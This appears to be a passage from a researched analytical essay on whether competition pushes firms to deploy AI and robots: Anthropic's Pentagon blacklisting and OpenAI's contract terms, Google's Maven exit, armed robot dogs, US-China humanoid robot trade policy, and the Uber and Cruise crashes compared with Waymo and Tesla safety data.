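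The disagreement between the courts affects what other companies risk by refusing a contract term. Under Lin's reading, a company that refuses should lose only the contract, while under the majority's, the refusal itself can justify excluding the company from the department's whole supply chain. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

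Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. A public refusal can encourage other suppliers to refuse, but punishing it publicly can frighten them into accepting, which makes the prediction that someone else will do it more accurate. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Still, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation.

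### Did OpenAI accept what Anthropic had refused?

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, on automated decisions with high stakes for people. The terms it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) differ from Anthropic's in wording and in how the company can enforce them.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
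| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Other uses | Those the usage policy allows | "All lawful purposes" |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, access only through the cloud, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff |

OpenAI says its agreement keeps the limits and strengthens them, with "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model installed on the weapon, while the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. OpenAI can run its own checks in the cloud, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. The company criticises competitors that relied mainly on usage policies, and Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used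 Claude supports that criticism.

On the opposing reading, little of the limit on weapons remained, because OpenAI's clause forbids only what another rule already forbids. The clause therefore requires human control of a particular weapon only if another rule does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

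The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says this would not matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives them some support, because the sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, January 2023, while the sentence about human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", without a date.

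OpenAI's argument about the cloud is stronger, though incomplete. Because of Russian jamming, a drone at the front needs software on board. Against an enemy without jammers, a drone could stay connected and take orders from a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI would then have to rely on its safety software and staff to notice and intervene. If they blocked an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful, OpenAI would be doing what the government had accused Anthropic of being able to do. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. That worry fits a company that runs safety software during use better than one whose only safeguard was a contract.

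The terms on surveillance did improve. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial sources, which addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic for the change, but the timing suggests that the public argument helped cause it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental.

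### How much did Anthropic's refusal change?

The Pentagon could still get a language model after Anthropic refused, because one substitute supplier had signed before the deadline and another signed on the same day. The chance of a substitute in the formula for what a refusal averts was therefore practically 1.

The delay is harder to judge, because signing a contract takes less time than putting a model to work. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting before it could support top-secret projects, and OpenAI said it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic tried to keep the gap short by offering to help move the work to another provider, since it wanted to stay out of two uses of AI, not to leave the armed forces without a model. In the earlier example of a weapon that causes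 harm over ten years, a six-month delay would avert a twentieth of the harm.

The degree of harm depends on the supplier with the loosest terms. If OpenAI's limits hold, its model will do less harm than Claude would have done without restrictions. But a department with several suppliers can choose one for each task. OpenAI's limits don't prevent harm if Grok can do the same job under a contract that allows every lawful use. They help only where OpenAI's model is clearly better or xAI's contract has its own limits.

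All of this assumes that there was harm to avert. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the excluded uses. If both are right, Anthropic's refusal has so far prevented nothing, because neither use would have happened even if it had agreed. The refusal would matter only if the Pentagon later wanted a weapon guided by a language model and the law still allowed it.

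Several facts that would settle the question are secret. Outsiders do not know whether any language model has chosen a target without a person's approval, whether OpenAI's staff have ever stopped a use of its models, or what the draft of 4 March contained about the two exceptions. The draft matters most for judging the refusal, because it would show whether the Pentagon was ready to accept limits from a supplier it valued.

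Later events suggest that the government did value Anthropic's technology. In April Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it by about mid-April. Hegseth's "many other vendors" could replace Claude for much of the military's work, but evidently not for everything the government wanted.

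### Google and Project Maven

Google's refusal eight years earlier had a clearer effect on who did the work. Project Maven began in 2017 to develop software that could recognise objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

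Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for military and intelligence agencies, took over much of the project and now makes the Maven Smart System. Google's withdrawal caused little delay because the Pentagon had about nine months to arrange the change. Palantir was also keener on the work than Google, like the man who would have taken George's job in Bernard Williams's example. It built a major business on Maven, which Google had treated as a small, embarrassing contract.

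Google's example did not persuade its main competitors either. Within months, the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that their companies would keep working with the Pentagon. This seems to support the no-difference version, though nobody can compare Palantir's Maven with the one Google would have built. Google's engineers might have made a more accurate system, which could have spared some bystanders, or a more capable one that the military would have used for more strikes.

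Google gave up its pledge on weapons in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use.

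Hassabis and Manyika used the version of the argument in which refusal puts the country at a disadvantage, which fits poorly with what happened to Maven. If Palantir replaced Google without much loss, Google's pledge had done the United States little harm, and ending it would add little to the country's strength. But the pledge had kept Google out of business that its competitors were winning. Competition between companies therefore explains Google's decision to end the pledge at least as well as competition between countries, although Google did not give that reason.

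### The robot makers' pledge

A company that sells machines on the open market may supply an army without meaning to. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and four other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible". They did not object to the weapons that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

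The pledge was never likely to keep guns off all robot dogs. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had presented one armed with a 6.5mm rifle a year earlier, together with the arms company SWORD International. Matthews (2026) writes in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive* that the US Marine Corps' special operations command was reportedly testing robot dogs with remotely operated weapons in 2024, and that in May of that year Chinese state television showed one firing an automatic rifle at a target during exercises with Cambodia.

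On 12 November 2026 El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, released a video of armed robot dogs beside Salvadoran soldiers at a stadium in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, where the soldiers were fighting gangs. The footage does not show the robots firing, and nobody has independently confirmed that they did. Salvadoran officials have not said whether a person has to fire the gun, so it is unclear whether the robots are autonomous weapons. In *Perros robóticos con fusiles*, the Spanish technology blogger Alvy (2026) names Unitree as the manufacturer, which no official has confirmed, and says the company had pleaded with people not to arm its robots.

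If Alvy is right, Unitree could have kept its promise not to arm robots and still had no control over what buyers attached to them. That would put it in a similar position to Anthropic, which also had rules for customers but could not see what they did. Supplying a model through the cloud, as OpenAI does, gives the supplier more control because the customer never holds a copy of the model. A robot maker could do something similar by requiring its machines to connect to a company server, but armies would be reluctant to buy a robot that its manufacturer could switch off.

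Reviewing a customer's intended use is weaker still, because the use can change after the sale. When El Salvador presented its robot dogs at an Independence Day parade in September, it said that they would detect and analyse illegal substances. The armed ones appeared in Haiti two months later. Matthews notes two possible reasons for arming them. A robot can go first into places that are dangerous for soldiers, and Bukele's government uses polished military videos to publicise its campaign. Fear of a rival's robots is an unlikely reason, because the gangs in Haiti are not known to have any.

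## Is rivalry between the United States and China speeding humanoid robots into use?

Unlike El Salvador, the United States and China each have a rival with robots of its own. Both governments now restrict trade in advanced robots on national security grounds. Sales of humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, rose steeply in 2026. The rise alone doesn't show that rivalry is putting robots to work, because most of the humanoids sold went to researchers, entertainers and centres that record training data.

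### How many humanoids there are and what they do

MERICS reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total. By comparison, China makes about 556,000 industrial robots a year. Most industrial robots in its factories are fixed machines built for a single job.

Analysts agree that humanoid robot shipments grew several-fold in the first half of 2026, but their counts differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier, with 78% in the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. China's industry ministry expects the country to build more than 100,000 in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China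 tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026). If IDC's count is right, reaching that total would require makers to deliver about three times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first.

Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. IDC found that research, education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. Given the totals above, other users received perhaps 2,300 robots in all of 2025 and about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted just over 22,000 shipments in the same half-year. It put manufacturing's share at 13% and warehousing's at 5% (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*), which together come to about 4,000 humanoids.

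Humanoid robots in factories mostly do simple jobs, such as carrying loads, sorting materials or checking quality. MERICS found that they struggle to assemble cables or insert small parts. In promotional videos of dancing and kickboxing, the robots are usually following a programme or a remote operator. MERICS doesn't estimate how many working robots depend on programmes or remote operators, so the sales figures don't show how autonomous the robots are.

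The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said humanoids in Chinese factories were "only half as efficient as humans". A maker has little reason to understate its own product. Their price makes this worse. An average Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, while one Chinese broker calculated that it would have to cost 160,000 to pay for itself. The broker assumed that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and that buyers want their money back in two years. The calculation is easy to extend to a slower robot, leaving out repairs and electricity:

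| Price (yuan) | Payback if it matches a worker | Payback if half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 3.75 years | 7.5 years |
| 500,000 | 6.25 years | 12.5 years |

A robot that worked two shifts at half a person's speed would do as much as one person does in one shift, so a factory that runs day and night has more reason to buy one.

There has been some progress since. According to 杨, AgiBot's robots now work on production lines for electronics and car parts, and in March Galbot announced that its two-armed, wheeled robot had passed acceptance on a line at the battery maker CATL. UBTech raised its forecast for 2026 shipments of its factory model to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. None of these reports includes output per robot, which would show whether the machines have become worth their price.

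Chinese makers also depend on the United States for the robot's computer, the part that matters most to autonomy. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot and Galbot were among the first customers for Nvidia's newest model. MERICS noted in early 2026 that American export controls had not focused on such chips, although this could change as the chips become more powerful. Washington could therefore slow China's progress on humanoids by restricting these chips.

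### What China's government wants from robots

The Chinese government named embodied AI in its annual work report in 2025 and made it a priority in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. A national venture fund and three regional funds have 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or give discounts to buyers of humanoids. Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei have large centres where robots practise tasks and startups get the resulting data.

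MERICS attributes these policies mainly to the domestic aims of growing the economy, replacing a shrinking workforce and keeping supply chains inside China. It also mentions surveillance and military modernisation. In June 2026 the government began an initiative to move robots from laboratories into workplaces. This also addressed a domestic problem, since more than four-fifths of the previous year's humanoids had gone to research, education, shows and data collection.

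The labour shortage can't be the whole explanation, because youth unemployment in China is about 17% and Chinese experts worry that robots will destroy jobs faster than they create them. MERICS judges that the government accepts this risk partly to gain a competitive advantage. But the competitors it has in mind include Germany and Japan, whose companies still supply the best industrial robots and many of the best parts. The desire to overtake them would be a reason to subsidise robots even if the United States had no humanoid industry.

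Competition inside China adds to the pressure. About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and at least four of the five largest have state-linked investors. The government has subsidised this rapid expansion, but in November 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned that the crowded market could produce too many robots and leave less money for research.

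### The American ban

American robot companies spent the first half of 2026 warning Congress about Chinese competition, and some called for a national robotics strategy. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, Boston Dynamics mentions "four Congressional hearings in the past five months". In the same collection, the head of Standard Bots, another American maker, says that subsidised foreign robots must not dominate the market "as they did solar". Both companies stand to gain from keeping Chinese robots out. MERICS lists the G1, made by China's Unitree, at about €11,650 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000.

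On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The ban covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots, but not robots fixed in place. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), shops can keep selling already-approved models, and the ban does not restrict what federal agencies can buy.

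The security agencies behind the ban said that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy, and that hackers or foreign spies could take control of the machines or use them to watch Americans. They had some evidence for the second risk. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes. Jonathan Roberts, an Australian professor of robotics, told ChinaTechNews that phones and self-driving cars can already collect similar data.

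The FCC's ban applies to every foreign country, and its fact sheet doesn't name China. Yet Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that China is widely understood to be the target, and Beijing called the ban protectionism, according to Associated Press' *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The agencies also refer to rivalry more generally in their reasoning, which begins by citing the Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes them on the importance of robots to "US military dominance".

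The rules are as well suited to bringing factories to the United States as to keeping out spies. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that a robot escapes the ban if it is built in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The ban therefore covers a robot built in Germany, but one designed in China could avoid it if the maker met both conditions. The Commerce Department's earlier rule on internet-connected cars, by contrast, applied only to cars with links to China or Russia.

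A maker that fails the test can ask the Pentagon for an exemption, but must state how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest in the United States. Sidley calls this industrial policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* supports the ban and describes it as primarily a security measure, but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates.

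A few days earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would forbid the Pentagon to buy humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The bill would close the gap the FCC left for military purchases.

### China's export controls

On 30 November China announced its own controls, which take effect on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence to sell legged robots abroad if the machines meet any of several thresholds, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with the battery, running at 20 kilometres an hour or working at −30°C. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) exempts two-legged robots from these thresholds, unless a buyer could join them into a controlled machine.

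The ministry does require licences for operating systems, simulators and model-training systems designed for legged robots of all types, and for the technology behind dexterous hands and groups of robots that work together. A foreign company can therefore buy a finished Chinese humanoid more easily than the tools to develop one. The announcement doesn't make clear whether an operating system already installed on an exported humanoid needs its own licence.

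The ministry justified the controls on national security grounds and did not name a rival. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), its spokesperson said that armies could use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and cited China's duty to prevent the spread of weapons. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed for the Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), thinks China wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries.

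China's controls came four months after the American ban, but they would be weak retaliation because they did not restrict exports of finished humanoids, the product the ban had hit. The timing fits at least as well with a response to Bukele's video of armed robot dogs in Haiti, which he had released 18 days before the controls. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson mentioned the video.

### Would the robots have come anyway?

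Even without American competitors, China would have a labour shortage, local governments eager for a new industry, and the schools, show organisers and data-collection centres that buy most of the robots today. Rivalry with the United States has probably added money and urgency, particularly for replacing foreign parts and software, but the pattern of sales offers little evidence that it created the demand.

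American restraint would probably not have stopped Chinese makers, so the independence premise is fairly strong here. The disadvantage premise is much weaker, because a country has not yet lost much if its factories lack robots that work at half a person's speed. It could lose more if the robots improve and it has no robot industry of its own.

In the United States, rivalry with China has so far done more to keep robots out than to bring them into use. Anton van den Hengel, an Australian professor of machine learning who runs a robotics company, told ChinaTechNews that a humanoid costs as little as $5,000 in China and that similar American machines cost four or five times as much. The loss to American buyers will grow, because Chinese makers can keep selling the models the FCC has approved and send out some software fixes, but cannot freely change the hardware.

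The ban may also apply to American robots. If an American company assembles a humanoid from $20,000 worth of parts, more than $13,000 of that must go on American parts to avoid the ban, and parts from allied countries don't count. A Chinese ranking cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for its strength in motors, sensors and other key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. Some companies will need exemptions to continue with their plans. Intel obtained one for its foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

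Supporters of the ban expect it to speed up deployment later. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compares the ban with the FCC's restrictions on foreign drones, which he calls "a shot in the arm" for American drone makers. If protected companies learn to build cheap robots, American factories could eventually use more of them than they would have without the ban. Protection could equally leave them with expensive robots and few competitors. Van den Hengel expects the ban to spur China's industry instead. Only a few months have passed, which is too little time to tell who is right.

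### A lasting lead or a stock of immature machines

The best argument for moving early comes from electric cars. According to MERICS, Tesla faced many Chinese companies that had state support and could make cars cheaply. Their cars were not very good at first, but the companies improved and are now ready to dominate the world market. Humanoids could follow the same path, since large orders lower the price of parts and China's many factories offer places to test the robots. Chinese companies already control much of the supply chain for humanoid parts.

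Data is a less certain advantage. The deployment-data loop works best when many similar robots share one model, as Amazon's do. China's humanoids come from about 150 makers, and MERICS notes that a lack of common hardware and software standards makes their data hard to share. Robots that repeat a programmed dance also collect no data on tasks such as packing boxes. Remotely controlled robots provide more useful data because they record how a person performs a task, but they require a paid operator.

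Buyers have a reason to wait if they expect prices to fall. Suppose a factory can buy a humanoid for 300,000 yuan now or for half that in two years, and the robot does half the work of a person who costs 80,000 a year. Buying now saves 80,000 in wages over the two years, but waiting saves 150,000 on the price, so waiting is better unless early experience with the robot is worth at least 70,000. If the government pays 30% of the price in both cases, that threshold falls to 25,000. Such subsidies can lead factories to buy robots that are not yet worth having.

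A robot maker can benefit from a sale that the buyer regrets, because even a disappointing robot brings in revenue and shows the maker's engineers which parts fail. China's government may be willing to subsidize such sales if it expects humanoid robots to become an export industry like electric cars. The risk is that 150 companies spend the money making similar robots and cutting prices, as China's own officials fear, and have too little left for the research that would make the robots useful.

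The market is also still small enough for latecomers to catch up. IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2030, about 30 times the number shipped in the first half of 2026. A maker that builds a much more dexterous robot in 2028 could sell far more than today's leaders have shipped. Cheap parts and manufacturing skill seem the most likely source of a lasting Chinese lead, and delaying American deployment by a year or two would have little effect on that lead.

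### Humanoid soldiers

Militaries are interested in humanoid robots, though most of the public evidence comes from demonstrations. In footage that appeared in early December 2026, a humanoid built by Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, seems to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock explosive charge beside four-legged "robot wolves". The report on the footage did not mention how many Norinco had built or whether the robot could act without an operator. Such footage could look the same whether the robot was a remotely operated prototype or an autonomous weapon in service.

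MERICS reports that many Chinese robotics companies try to distance themselves from military uses. They may find that hard, because the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces and civilian companies to share technology. Still, China's export rules suggest that the government does not expect humanoid soldiers soon. The commerce ministry controls exports of heavy or fast four-legged robots but leaves two-legged ones largely free to export, which the Associated Press attributes to their limited military potential.

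## Does competition between companies make driverless cars and robots less safe?

Driverless cars crash on public streets, so they offer better evidence than military robots of how competition affects safety. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged another along a street. Both companies were competing with Waymo, but that alone doesn't show that competition made their cars dangerous. It did so only if someone took a risk that they wouldn't have taken without a rival.

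### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a paid operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

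The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could not prevent.

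Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After Herzberg's death, Uber solved the interference by changing the frequency of its radar.

With both braking systems suppressed, Herzberg's safety depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000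 people and had no safety department.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing failures. It did not list competition, and the evidence of pressure to catch up comes from journalists. Uber began its programme in 2015, six years after Waymo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Uber death is investigated, its chief faces a crossroads* (2018). In the months before the crash, Uber's cars had trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions by the operator, far less than Waymo's and General Motors' cars, according to Business Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation.

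Later that year Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal emails. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration at the end of the year. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve sharply by itself. They said this was for safety, because braking hard for something that wasn't there could cause a crash. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

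These employees describe people who were worried mainly about their own chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. He had taken over in 2017, was due to ride in one of the cars in about April 2018, and might have cancelled the project. Waymo's lead made cancellation more likely, so rivalry added to the pressure, but managers of an expensive project can fear cancellation even without a competitor. Fortune (2018) also noted frequent accounts of poor leadership in the unit and a high turnover of engineers.

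Competition probably most clearly affected how many operators Uber put in each car. Companies then judged their progress partly by how many miles their cars drove without help, and using one operator per car let Uber drive more miles. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". But competition doesn't explain why supervisors didn't watch the recordings, since that failure would have taken little time to correct. Uber didn't benefit from its haste either. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, resumed at a maximum of 25 miles per hour, and sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

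### Cruise's crash and what it left out

In 2023, San Francisco was the only city in the world where two driverless taxi companies competed on the same streets (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*). Waymo was competing with Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled.

On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her. It stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. It could have gone up to 100 feet. According to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the official inquiry, it stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misidentified as a faulty sensor.

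By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met several regulators that day and tried to show them a video of it, but a bad connection interrupted some of the showings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. That afternoon Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but it left the dragging out of the written reports it filed that day and a week later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers.

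Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what went wrong. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm concluded that nobody had intentionally misled regulators, and blamed failed leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Prosecutors later took a harsher view. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. A company has less reason to falsely accept responsibility for a crime than to accept a milder conclusion from lawyers it hired.

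Competition is a poor explanation for the omission. According to Luu's notes, the company's leaders were fixated on news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. A company with no competitors would also want to correct such stories, and might be tempted to leave out the part that made it look worse.

Rivalry explains more about how fast Cruise had been expanding. Employees told The New York Times that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, put speed ahead of safety and wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller competitor Lyft (*G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly*, 2023). Cruise hurried because it hoped to win the market, but its managers could have chosen a slower pace without falling behind. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, about a year before Waymo, and by 2023 it was testing in 15 cities. Craig Glidden,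 who became Cruise's president after the crash, said the company "was really moving fast and other competitors were not", in a New York Times article reprinted by The Star (2024).

It is also uncertain whether the hurry caused the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars or the company's safety procedures, so its report can't show that more testing would have revealed the fault. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles a month after the crash to correct the fault.

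Vogt resigned, and Cruise stopped all its driving in the United States and laid off a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). GM blamed the cost of expanding and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (Fortune, 2024). The collision alone might not have ended the business, since the police considered the human driver most at fault. Cruise lost the permit it needed to compete because it failed to tell regulators everything.

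### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's main American competitor is now Tesla. Waymo owns its taxis, equips them with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and runs them in areas it has already mapped. Tesla relies on cameras. It first sold its software to ordinary drivers, who must watch the road while the software steers. In June 2025 it began offering taxi rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, and around September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a taxi designed to have no driver.

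| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Over 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 | About 1,000 robotaxis in October 2026, plus software in customers' cars |
| Person responsible inside the car | None | None in a driverless taxi; the owner when using driver assistance |
| Company's own comparison with human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes | A ninth as many major collisions with driver assistance |
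| Recent official action | California freeway ban | Federal review of a complaint about speeding near schools |

Waymo calculates that its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo also calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three such crashes. The company produced these figures, but outside researchers have examined its methods. Quartz (2026) reports that earlier work in the same series involved the insurer Swiss Re and passed peer review.

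The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police during about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

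Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers have somewhat more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Still, two organisations with different interests found large reductions in less severe crashes, which is good evidence that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers in most of the places they serve.

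Nobody can make an equally good comparison for Tesla's taxis. Its Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless taxi work at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Without the number of miles driven, we can't tell whether eight crashes is a good record.

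Far more crashes involve the software in customers' cars. In July 2026 Tesla reported a record 236 crashes with driver assistance in use, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). These figures don't show that the software caused the crashes, and the count would rise as more people used the software even if it became no more dangerous. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Motorhead also notes that city driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of miles within a year, and this could explain part of the increase.

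Federal crash records would help settle the matter, but many details of Tesla's crashes in them are withheld from the public, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) complain in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Waymo publishes its mileage by city. Publishing a good safety record wins a company customers and permits, so competition can encourage openness in a company that is ahead on safety, but it gives a company that is behind a reason to withhold its data.

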